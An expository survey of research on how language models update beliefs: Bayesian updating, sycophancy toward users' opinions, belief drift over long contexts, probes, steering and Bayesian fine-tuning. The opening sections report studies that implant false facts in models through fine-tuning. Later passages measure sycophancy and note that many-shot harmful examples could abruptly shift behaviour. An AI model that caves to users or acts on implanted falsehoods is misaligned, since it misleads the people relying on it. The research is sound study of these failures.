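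Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the effect of fine-tuning from a prompt. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, the model still retracted the false facts more readily than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

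When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from. This measure counts that as a failure, so the model's 9% does not mean that it ignored the tag. A reasoner who may later have to judge a source's reliability needs to remember which source a fact came from. The training taught the model to treat a report as something it already knew, and so to drop information that Bayes' rule would use.

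Fine-tuning can also affect more than the fact it targets. In the same study, models had to judge whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at this, while the model trained with tags kept most of its ability.

### Documents that warn the reader

A result reported in May 2026 suggests that fine-tuning preserves qualifications poorly. Researchers fine-tuned models on documents asserting false claims, and in one model, measured belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 92.4%. When the documents included warnings that the claims were false, measured belief still reached 88.6% on average. The same material did not have this effect when the model read it in context.

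If we treat these percentages as probabilities, the documents without warnings multiplied the odds on the claims by about 470, and those with warnings by about 300. A Bayesian who reads a document that states a claim and then labels it false should keep the odds about the same or lower them.

One possible explanation is the training penalty. The model lowers this penalty by raising the probability of each sentence that asserts the claim, whether or not a warning comes with it. An ideal predictor would raise the probability only where a warning appears, but if all the fine-tuning documents carry warnings, the model sees no examples of what to write without one. Sutradhar and Roger's results show that models can learn to make a claim depend on a label, at least after training on many facts with different labels.

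### Examples that contradict learned meanings

Context has limits too. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested whether examples in a prompt can overturn the meaning of a word. This early study used Llama and Falcon models from 2023. The researchers gave them sentences with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, so that praise counted as negative. They repeated this with other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and added examples until the context was full.

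The models did learn from the examples. They predicted swapped labels better than chance, and they distinguished between two of the researchers' private messages, which were not in any training text. They learned arbitrary labels, A and B, faster than swapped ones and more slowly than ordinary ones, as one would expect if training supplied the prior. But their forecasts for swapped labels stopped improving while still much less certain than those for ordinary labels. Telling the models about the swap helped at first but did not close the gap.

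A strong prior cannot easily explain a permanent gap. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the labels being swapped, and each example is nine times as likely if they are swapped as if they aren't. After seven examples, the odds favour a swap by nearly 5 to 1, and after ten by about 3,500 to 1. A prior that also allowed for random labels would delay this but not prevent it. So either the models' implied hypotheses included no clean swap, or the models could not do the calculation well. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't overcome the lasting effect of preferences from training. Their conclusion applies to the models they tested, whose contexts were far shorter than those of current models.

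Another test changed the labelling partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and swapped examples, the models favoured whichever kind had come last, much as the models in the coin experiments favoured recent flips.

### A user's opinion as evidence

Labelled examples are evidence about what a label means. A user who says "I think this is true" also provides evidence, but how a model should respond to it is less obvious. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users too readily sycophancy, and they commonly measure it by how often a model changes its answer after a user disagrees. But a Bayesian should sometimes change its answer too, because the user's disagreement is evidence.

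Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.30, and a user says the claim is true. If such users are right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, they are four times as likely to say this when the claim is true as when it is false. Bayes' rule then raises the probability to 0.63. If such users are right 95% of the time, it rises to 0.89. If the user would say the same thing either way, it stays at 0.30.

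A model can be right to defer almost completely to a user, for example when the user reports their own allergy. A user's opinion adds little evidence if they formed it from a document the model has already taken into account. Repeating it more forcefully also adds little, unless people tend to insist more when they are right.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate sycophancy from this kind of updating. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how an unfinished negotiation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. Each question included evidence and had three versions. One contained no opinion, one included a named person's belief in the outcome, and one presented that belief as the user's own, with the words "I believe". If the user is no better informed than the named person, changing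 whose belief it is should not change the model's answer.

They measured each shift as a change in the logarithm of the odds. The last column shows where the change from a named person to the user would take a probability of 50%:

| Model | Shift for a named person | Further shift for the user | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
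| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Every model shifted further when the user held the opinion, but for the two commercial models the extra shift was small. GPT-4o mini shifted mostly because someone held the opinion, and much less because that person was the user. An experiment that compared only the first and last versions of the question would have counted both shifts as sycophancy.

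Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. They then calculated the posterior implied by these numbers, a consistency test like those described earlier. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the models' root mean square error relative to this posterior ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral. Adding the opinion raised the error for some models and lowered it for others, by at most 0.06, so most of the inconsistency was present without it.

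The study reports that users' opinions increased the error when a model's estimate was already too high. This result was inevitable, because the comparison covers cases in which the estimate was above the calculated posterior and then rose further. The cases where the estimate had been too low are more informative. In those, the user's opinion usually brought the estimate closer to the posterior, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason.

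A larger problem is that the calculated posterior accounts for the evidence but not the opinion. If the opinion is also evidence, as the paper argues, the correct posterior after hearing it is somewhat higher, so the error measure counts some legitimate updating as error. The comparison with a named person avoids this problem if the user and that person are equally reliable. But a user might know more about their own negotiation than a stranger does, or might have more reason for wishful thinking.

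### Changes over a long conversation

An opinion can also build up gradually. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them complete a long task and then asked the question again. In one task, a model debated a model from another developer about moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by political authors and answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. The researchers also measured behaviour through choices that imply a position, just as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism.

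The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed:

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
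| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, the change in GPT-5's stated belief rose to 72.7%. In tests of GPT-5 and Claude, stated positions changed early in a conversation, while behaviour kept changing over ten rounds. The debate figures probably overstate how unstable the models are in general, because the safety questions were ones the two models already disagreed on.

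Some of this movement could be a response to good arguments, and political and moral questions have no agreed posterior to compare it with. The martingale property still offers a partial check. A Bayesian who knows in advance that a book will argue for one side should not expect to move towards that side on average. Somebody chose the book for its position, so the fact that it argues for that position is weak evidence that the position is right. Geng and colleagues found that close reading moved models' stated beliefs towards the politics of the texts. If that holds across many books on both sides, the models are giving one-sided material too much weight.

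However, the net movement was much smaller than it appears from the table. Although 13.5% of GPT-5's answers changed, its stated positions moved a net 7.2 percentage points towards conservative views after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive views after progressive ones. Many of the changes must have gone against the text, and some may be ordinary variation between a model's answers to the same question.

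To find out what caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues identified the sentences in the reading material closest in meaning to each survey question. Hiding up to 200 of them did not consistently reduce the shifts, and they conclude that the text's overall framing matters more than particular information. The results for Grok 4 complicate that conclusion. With conservative texts, its answers changed in 83% to 90% of cases when the relevant sentences were hidden, and in 77% to 90% of cases when it read only those sentences. Either part of the text could shift the answers alone, so the experiment does not show which part had the effect when the model read both.

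### Revising beliefs that are simply true or false

The AGM theory offers a different standard of rational revision, one that doesn't use probabilities. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains that the theory represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language. A person either accepts a sentence or does not, and the theory gives rules for how the set of accepted sentences may change.

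The AGM theory of belief revision covers a case in which Bayes' rule gives no answer. Someone certain that a shop closes on Sundays gives zero probability to finding it open on one. If they do find it open, applying the rule means dividing by zero. AGM requires them to accept what they have learned, give up enough old beliefs to avoid a contradiction, and keep the rest.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests language models on these requirements with 2,400 synthetic scenarios. All seven models tested usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they often changed more than necessary, dropping beliefs that the new information did not affect. Over a series of revisions, they also kept using information that had been withdrawn. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than standard chat models but got worse faster over a series. On an earlier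 benchmark, described in *Belief Revision* (2024), about 30 models similarly struggled to withdraw conclusions when new premises undercut them.

A reasoner can fail an AGM test while still following Bayes' rule. Suppose someone accepts any claim with a probability above 0.8. They accept that a parcel will arrive today because they give it a 0.875 chance. They also think there is a 0.30 chance of snow, and that the parcel has a 0.70 chance of arriving if it snows and 0.95 if it doesn't. When it snows, they correctly lower the probability to 0.70 and stop accepting that the parcel will arrive. Under AGM, they should keep the belief, because snow contradicts nothing they had accepted. This justification is weaker in purely logical scenarios, since a fact that has no bearing on a belief should not change its probability either. Continuing to use withdrawn information is an error under both AGM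 and Bayes' rule.

### Forecasts revised after news

When a model reads news about an unresolved question, it has to combine a trained-in prior with real evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) introduced EvolveCast, a benchmark that gives models information from after their training data ends and compares their revisions with those of human forecasters. The models often revised their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough, and occasionally in the wrong direction. Human forecasters are a sensible reference here, but they can also underreact or overreact, so matching them would not show that a model had reached the correct posterior.

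Models also appeared cautious when compared with prediction markets. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models given news sources and the market's current probabilities mostly made less extreme forecasts than the market. However, the comparison covers only outcomes that happened. A higher probability always looks better for those outcomes in hindsight, so the result does not establish that the models' caution was a mistake.

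Scoring each forecast against what happened avoids this problem if the questions include both kinds of outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the forecasts of two AI agents as they searched for information. On 126 questions modelled on a prediction market, their Brier scores improved by about 0.03 between the first recorded forecast and the last. Their confidence rose by only 1.6 percentage points over the same period, so the agents had not simply become more confident.

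One of those questions asked whether a price would reach $188 in a particular week. An agent found a reported high of $189.33 and put the probability at 0.98. It revised its forecast after learning that the rules counted only prices after the market for the question had opened. The reported price had not changed, but the agent had overestimated how strongly it supported a "yes". A Bayesian who had not yet read the rules would have allowed for the possibility that the reported high didn't count, and given a probability below 0.98.

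## What probes and interventions find inside the models

Two networks can make the same forecasts in different ways. After heads, heads, tails, the correct forecast for the collection of two coins is 0.625. One network might calculate the posterior for the two coins and average over it. Another might store 0.625 for any record with one more head than tails, without representing either coin. Because both networks make the same forecasts for such records, some researchers examine their activations to tell them apart.

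A *linear probe* estimates a quantity, such as the posterior, from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs for which she knows the correct value. She then finds the weighted sum of the activations that best predicts this value and checks it on new inputs. An *ablation* removes part of the activations to see how the output changes. *Activation steering* shifts the activations in a chosen direction, as in the coin experiments by Li and colleagues. None of these methods changes the network's weights.

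A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. In the two-coin case, the logarithm of the odds is the number of heads minus the number of tails, times log 3. This is a weighted sum of the flips, so a probe could calculate it from activations that only held a copy of the flips, even if the network had done no updating. Even if the network did compute a posterior, that posterior might not affect its forecast. Ablation and steering test for an effect, but they can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the output may then change because the network is damaged.

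### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for a posterior inside small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. A *belief state* is the posterior over the hidden states of such a process, given the tokens so far. If η is the list of these probabilities, a new token x changes it to

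η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in one particular state, moves to another particular state and emits x. The formula accounts for the change of state and applies Bayes' rule in one step.

One of their processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Suppose that at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.70 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.60, or either of the other tokens with probability 0.20 each. If an observer starts with probability 1/3 on each state and sees A, the first state's token, the belief state becomes (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Accounting for a possible move before the next token changes this to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), and seeing a second A raises the first probability to 0.73.

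A belief state made up of three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, and a linear probe recovered nearly the same fractal from the final layer's 64 activations. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers randomly reassigned the belief states to inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the probe alone was not producing the fractal.

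In Mess3, belief states that are far apart also give different forecasts of the next token, so the probe might have found only the forecasts. In a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, different belief states can give the same next-token forecast. An observer who starts watching partway through and sees 0, 1 knows that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0. If the observer sees 1, 0 instead, the 0 may or may not have been the random bit. In both cases the next token has a 0.5 chance of being 0, but the chance that the token after that is 0 is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A network that kept only its next-token forecast would lose information it needed one step later.

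Shai and colleagues tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token forecast. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between those decoded from the network's activations, while differences in next-token forecasts explained only 31%. The probe needed activations from all the layers together and failed on the final layer alone, where the network needs only the next-token forecast.

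These results are evidence that the networks contained a posterior, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used it to update. A failed probe would not have been conclusive either, because another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the same task perfectly, yet its belief states were not linearly readable.

### How attention constrains the update

The exact calculation is sequential, because each belief state depends on the previous one. An attention layer instead reads all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer could do under this constraint and compared it with networks trained on Mess3. Their rule starts from π, the long-run probability of each state, and adds a separate correction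 for every token:

belief = π + Σ [P(state now | that token alone) − π]

In the example above, a single A raises its state's probability by 0.27, and this correction is multiplied by 0.55 with each further step. After two As, the rule gives 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.15 = 0.75, close to the exact 0.73. After a long run of As, it gives 0.93, while the exact answer is 0.82, because the rule treats each token as if it were the only evidence.

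The activations just after attention closely matched this rule, and the attention weights shrank with distance by the predicted factor. The feed-forward layer then transformed these activations into close approximations of the exact belief states. Piotrowski and colleagues could not give a formula for that step, and the match worsened when the tokens were very informative about the hidden state.

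The theory also predicted that networks with one attention head would do poorly on some processes. If a process stays in its state with probability 0.20 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.40, evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later and weak evidence for it two steps later. A token's correction therefore has to alternate in sign, which one head can't produce because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did perform worse on such processes, and a second head, pushing in the opposite direction, fixed the problem. Confirming this predicted limitation is better evidence for the mechanism than a successful probe.

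Agarwal and colleagues proposed a different calculation for small networks trained on matchings, in which the network eliminates hypotheses. Transformers may therefore have several ways of updating. Piotrowski and colleagues studied only one family of processes and expect deeper networks to be more complicated.

### Context as evidence and steering as a prior

Nobody can list the hidden states of a full-sized language model, but researchers can study a single hypothesis. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would say statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." Each prompt gave as many as 128 answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, before the question. The hypothesis is that the model should answer as that persona.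 The researchers also steered the models with a vector, the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts.

They propose that the examples act as evidence and the steering as a change of prior. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so the two should add on a logarithmic scale:

log odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the model's answers.

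For example, suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence grows as the square root of N. Steering adds 2 to the log odds.

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The same push changes the probability by 0.10 with no examples and by 0.38 with four or sixteen. It also cuts the number of examples needed to reach even odds from 16 to 4. A small increase in the push or in the number of examples could therefore change behaviour abruptly, which matters for attacks that fill a model's context with examples of harmful answers.

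In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's probabilities at an average of 0.98 across five personas. Predictions of how many examples would bring the odds to even correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97. The persona's answer was "yes" for only half of the statements, so the steering did not simply make "yes" more likely.

The fit supports the additive pattern more strongly than exact Bayesian updating. Under exact updating, independent examples should each add the same amount to the log odds, so α should be zero. Bigelow and colleagues allowed a positive α because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from examples. They had no independent measure of the model's prior or of the strength of the evidence. The formula also describes average behaviour better than individual answers.

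Calling the steering term a prior is also partly a choice of words, because one extra piece of evidence, equally strong in every context, would add the same constant. In coin experiments by Li and colleagues, steering changed forecasts only briefly, which suggests that not all steering acts like a lasting prior. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect on one of the models, Phi-4-mini.

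### A trace of uncertainty in larger models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, examined nine open language models for a structure they had found in small networks. In the small networks, one of the directions in which the value vectors varied most ordered the inputs by how uncertain the correct forecast was. To look for a similar direction in the language models, they took the value vectors that the last attention layer computes for a prompt's final token and found the directions in which these vary most.

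They then gave the models up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label. The reference was a Beta-Bernoulli model, the coin calculation with a uniform prior over θ, the share of positive words. Labels are right 90% of the time, so the probability of seeing the label "positive" is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ). One such label raises the expected share from 0.50 to 0.63. It would rise to 0.67 if labels were never wrong.

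The table compares five of the models. The error is the average difference between the entropy of a model's forecast and that of the Bayesian calculation.

| Model | Variation in two main directions, mixed prompts | Same, mathematics prompts | Error, in bits | Correlation of main direction with Bayesian entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 48% | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 61% | 64% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
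| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 74% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14% | 39% | 0.59 | 0.03 |

In four of the models, activations moved along one main direction as the evidence accumulated. But even the smallest error was far above that of the small network trained on matchings. In three models, mathematics prompts concentrated the variation in activations, which the researchers relate to the simpler structure in small networks. They acknowledge that the narrower vocabulary of these prompts could produce the same effect.

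The reference calculation is a weak standard too. Its formula uses only the number of labels of each kind, so shuffling the labels among the words should leave the posterior unchanged. But Agarwal and colleagues treat shuffled labels as no evidence, and they report that the activations no longer moved when the labels were shuffled. The models may therefore have been responding to whether the labels fitted the words, which the formula leaves out.

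Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction associated with uncertainty from five layers of Pythia-410M at once. The direction's correlation with the uncertainty of the model's forecasts fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of those forecasts against the Bayesian reference changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions instead slightly improved the accuracy. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not carry it out.

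DeepSeek-V2-Lite's activations became more concentrated for mathematics prompts, as the theory predicts, but they hardly tracked the evidence from labelled words. Finding this structure therefore doesn't show that a model updates. Removing it needn't stop the updating either, but the ablation of Pythia-410M doesn't rule out an internal posterior, because the information could be spread over many directions. Pythia-410M was also poorly calibrated on this task before the ablation, so there was little Bayesian behaviour to damage.

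The paper's figures need some caution because it gives the share of variation in Pythia-410M's first direction on mixed prompts as 80% in one place and 12% to 25% in another. One passage also says the researchers did not intervene on the activations, but two others describe experiments in which they did.

### Decoded beliefs, stated beliefs and actions

Models sometimes contain more accurate information than they report. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, May 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on games with hidden information. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the model has to infer from past rounds how often its opponent chooses each. The other games were a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

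The researchers trained linear probes to estimate hidden quantities from the activations just before the model chose its move, and separately asked the model for its own estimates. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the model's stated ones for four of the five quantities. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they could not train an ordinary probe.

Another check was whether the probes themselves were doing the inference. A similar formula fitted directly to the game's history did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's habits, which are close to a simple count. It was near chance for quantities that require more calculation, such as the game's equilibrium strategies, so the networks must have done some of that calculation.

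The probes still had an advantage over the stated estimates, because the researchers fitted the probes to thousands of games with known answers. If a model's stated estimate were 80% whenever the true figure was 65%, a formula fitted to its stated estimates could correct the error, just as a probe can correct a distorted internal estimate. Part of the gap may therefore come from training the probe.

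Decoded beliefs changed in a nearly Bayesian way at first, but less so later. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another 40%. A Bayesian would double the odds on the first type after every A, whether in round 1 or round 10. The researchers compared such expected changes with the actual ones, using the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient that Imran and colleagues had applied to token probabilities. In the repeated games, the coefficient for decoded beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. The updates were also about the right size at first but became too small. Stated beliefs also became less Bayesian, though they were less coherent to begin with.

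The models chose worse moves than either kind of belief would justify. A program that chose the best move given the decoded belief earned more than the model in about 95% of the repeated games. Llama's payoffs were only 34% of the way from random to optimal. Steering the decoded belief shifted Llama's choices in the expected direction in roughly 70% of those games, compared with 50% by chance, but often had no reliable effect in the other two models.

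However, not all of this is a failure to use beliefs. The payoffs in the repeated games were independent random numbers, so in half of the games one move is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses badly there has failed to compare payoffs. The models also tended to choose the letter A. They often gave the better move a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. The 95% also includes gains of any size, however small.

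Behavioural tests alone could not have separated these problems, because a poor move might come from a wrong estimate of the opponent, a correct estimate that the model didn't use, or a preference for a particular letter. The gap between belief and action may be smaller in newer systems. Sobotka and colleagues compared stated beliefs with moves for GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The gap largely closed in games with two moves but reappeared in games with three.

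### A stricter test

To establish that a network forecasts from an internal posterior in the two-coin case, a researcher would need to change that posterior and check that the forecasts change to match. After heads, heads, tails, the researcher would find the activations that encode the 0.75 probability that the coin is the 0.75 coin and change them to encode 0.25. The forecast for the next flip should then fall from 0.625 to 0.375, and the probability of two heads in a row from 0.44 to 0.19. If the next flip lands heads, the new forecast should be 0.50 instead of 0.70. If the network had merely stored an answer for each record of flips, changing a single quantity would not produce all these changes.

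None of these studies carried out the whole test. Bigelow and colleagues came closest, because their steering combined predictably with later evidence, but they inferred the prior and the strength of the evidence from the same behaviour they were explaining. Even a network that passed the test could have hypotheses that don't suit the data, as it would if the flips came from a fair coin.

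## Training models to update as Bayes' rule prescribes

Training is another way to find out why language models update poorly. If a model fails a test of updating but passes it after a little training on suitable examples, its architecture was not the obstacle. The small transformers in earlier experiments learned to follow Bayes' rule closely, but each started from scratch and learned a narrow kind of task. Those experiments don't show how easily more training would change the patterns a language model has already learned.

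Kim and colleagues penalized drifting answers, which rewarded consistency, but a model can be consistent without responding to evidence at all. A task whose posterior can be calculated gives a better training target.

### Recommending flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which are described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller then reveals their own choice. The prompt never states the traveller's preferences, so the model has to infer them from these choices.

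Each traveller has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features, where a negative weight means they prefer low values. The features are scaled from 0 to 1, and the traveller chooses the flight with the highest total of weight times value. For example, suppose a traveller has weights of −1 for price, −0.5 for duration and 0 for the rest. A flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8 scores −0.60, while one with a price of 0.6 and a duration of 0.1 scores −0.65, so the traveller prefers the first. There are 5⁴ − 1, or 624, possible sets of preferences, excluding the traveller who is indifferent to everything.

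A program called the Bayesian Assistant computes the correct posterior. It starts by giving all 624 sets of preferences the same probability. The likelihood of a choice is 1 if a set of preferences would lead to it and 0 if not, so the program updates by crossing out every set that the choice contradicts and dividing the probability equally among the rest. It then averages the preference weights in the remaining sets and recommends the flight that scores best on those averages.

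After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

They treat these figures as an upper bound, but they are not quite one, because the test counts correct predictions and the program instead maximizes the traveller's expected satisfaction. Suppose the traveller's weight for price is −0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.1, so if the flights differ only in price, the program recommends the most expensive one, although the traveller will probably choose the cheapest.

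Most language models hardly improved between the first round and the fifth. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B improved the most, from 45% to 58%. Human volunteers who played the assistant for some of the travellers went from 39% to 47%. In further tests on Gemma, asking for step-by-step reasoning, describing the flights in numbers and extending the conversation to 30 rounds made little difference.

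Poor updating only partly explains this plateau. When the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences, Gemma's accuracy in recommending flights was still only 38%. It no longer had to infer the preferences, so low accuracy on this task doesn't by itself show a failure to update.

### Training on guesses and on true choices

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each traveller, and compared two versions of the training text. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight that the traveller truly preferred. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. This table gives accuracy after the first round and after the fifth:

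| Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Both kinds of training produced models that improved as they saw more choices, but training on the Bayesian guesses worked better for all three models. Models trained this way matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation about 80% of the time, so their architecture did not prevent them from updating on this task. Training took about an hour per model on four high-end processors, which suggests the ability was fairly easy to add.

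Models learn more from training on Bayesian guesses, which are sometimes wrong, than from training on the right answers. Suppose that 60% of travellers care only about price and 40% only about duration. In the first round, one flight is both the cheapest and the shortest, and everybody chooses it. The second round offers a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one. The Bayesian guess is always the cheap flight, because the evidence so far favours it. The true choice is the cheap flight in 60% of the conversations and the fast one in 40%, although nothing in the preceding text distinguishes these conversations.

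With unlimited data, training on the true choices would still work, because the model would learn to give the cheap flight its posterior predictive probability of 0.60, by the same argument as for the two coins. But with only ten such conversations, there would be a 17% chance that most ended with the fast flight. The Bayesian guess would be the cheap flight in all ten. Using these guesses as labels removes the variation caused by information the model doesn't have, so each example shows more clearly how the recommendation should follow from the evidence.

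This may not be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples. They also trained Gemma on true choices but replaced 40% of them, roughly the Bayesian Assistant's error rate, with random wrong answers. Gemma's final accuracy was only 45%. This ruled out the idea that occasional errors help simply by stopping a model from memorizing, since an error helps only if it is the best guess from the available evidence.

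Qiu and colleagues hypothesized that imitating the guesses would teach a model to maintain uncertainty. However, a guess with a 0.60 chance of being right looks the same in the training text as one with a 0.99 chance. A model that imitated the guesses perfectly would give the cheap flight a probability near 1, even though the posterior predictive is 0.60. This training therefore rewards the right decision, but the model's probability for a flight no longer forecasts what the traveller will choose.

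### Hotels, shopping and human travellers

The researchers then gave the same models two tasks that they had not seen in training. In one, travellers chose between hotels that differed in distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. The other used descriptions of real products and shoppers with goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt. Nobody could easily write a Bayesian program for the shopping task, because the possible preferences are too varied to list. The table gives accuracy after five rounds:

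| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping | Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Models trained directly on shopping conversations reached 81% to 84%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers, suggests that models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". The results support a narrower claim, because in all three tasks a person with fixed preferences repeatedly picks the best of several options. In the shopping task, training on true choices accounts for 23 of Qwen's 26 points of improvement, so most of that gain did not depend on the Bayesian guesses.

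When 500 human volunteers chose the flights, every system was less accurate than with simulated travellers, because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because many people want cheap flights, but they did not improve over the rounds. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses improved, and they outperformed the Assistant itself.

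This is probably because the program's likelihood function assumes that travellers never make mistakes, so a single careless choice can permanently rule out a person's real preferences. The fine-tuned models imitated the program imperfectly and seem not to have copied that certainty. In simulations, the fine-tuned Gemma also outperformed the program when travellers chose a less preferred flight between 10% and 60% of the time. A Bayesian program that allowed for mistakes would be a fairer comparison.

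### Acting, representing, using and computing

A model can make the same recommendations as the Bayesian Assistant without calculating them in the same way. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, looks inside the models that Qiu and colleagues trained. It asks four questions: whether a model acts like a Bayesian, whether its activations represent the correct beliefs, whether it uses those beliefs, and whether it computes its choice from them as the Bayesian Assistant would. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B:

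| Test | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Acting: agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Representing: KL divergence of the decoded belief from the correct one after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Using: accuracy after a change to the internal belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Computing: agreement when a program chooses from the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |

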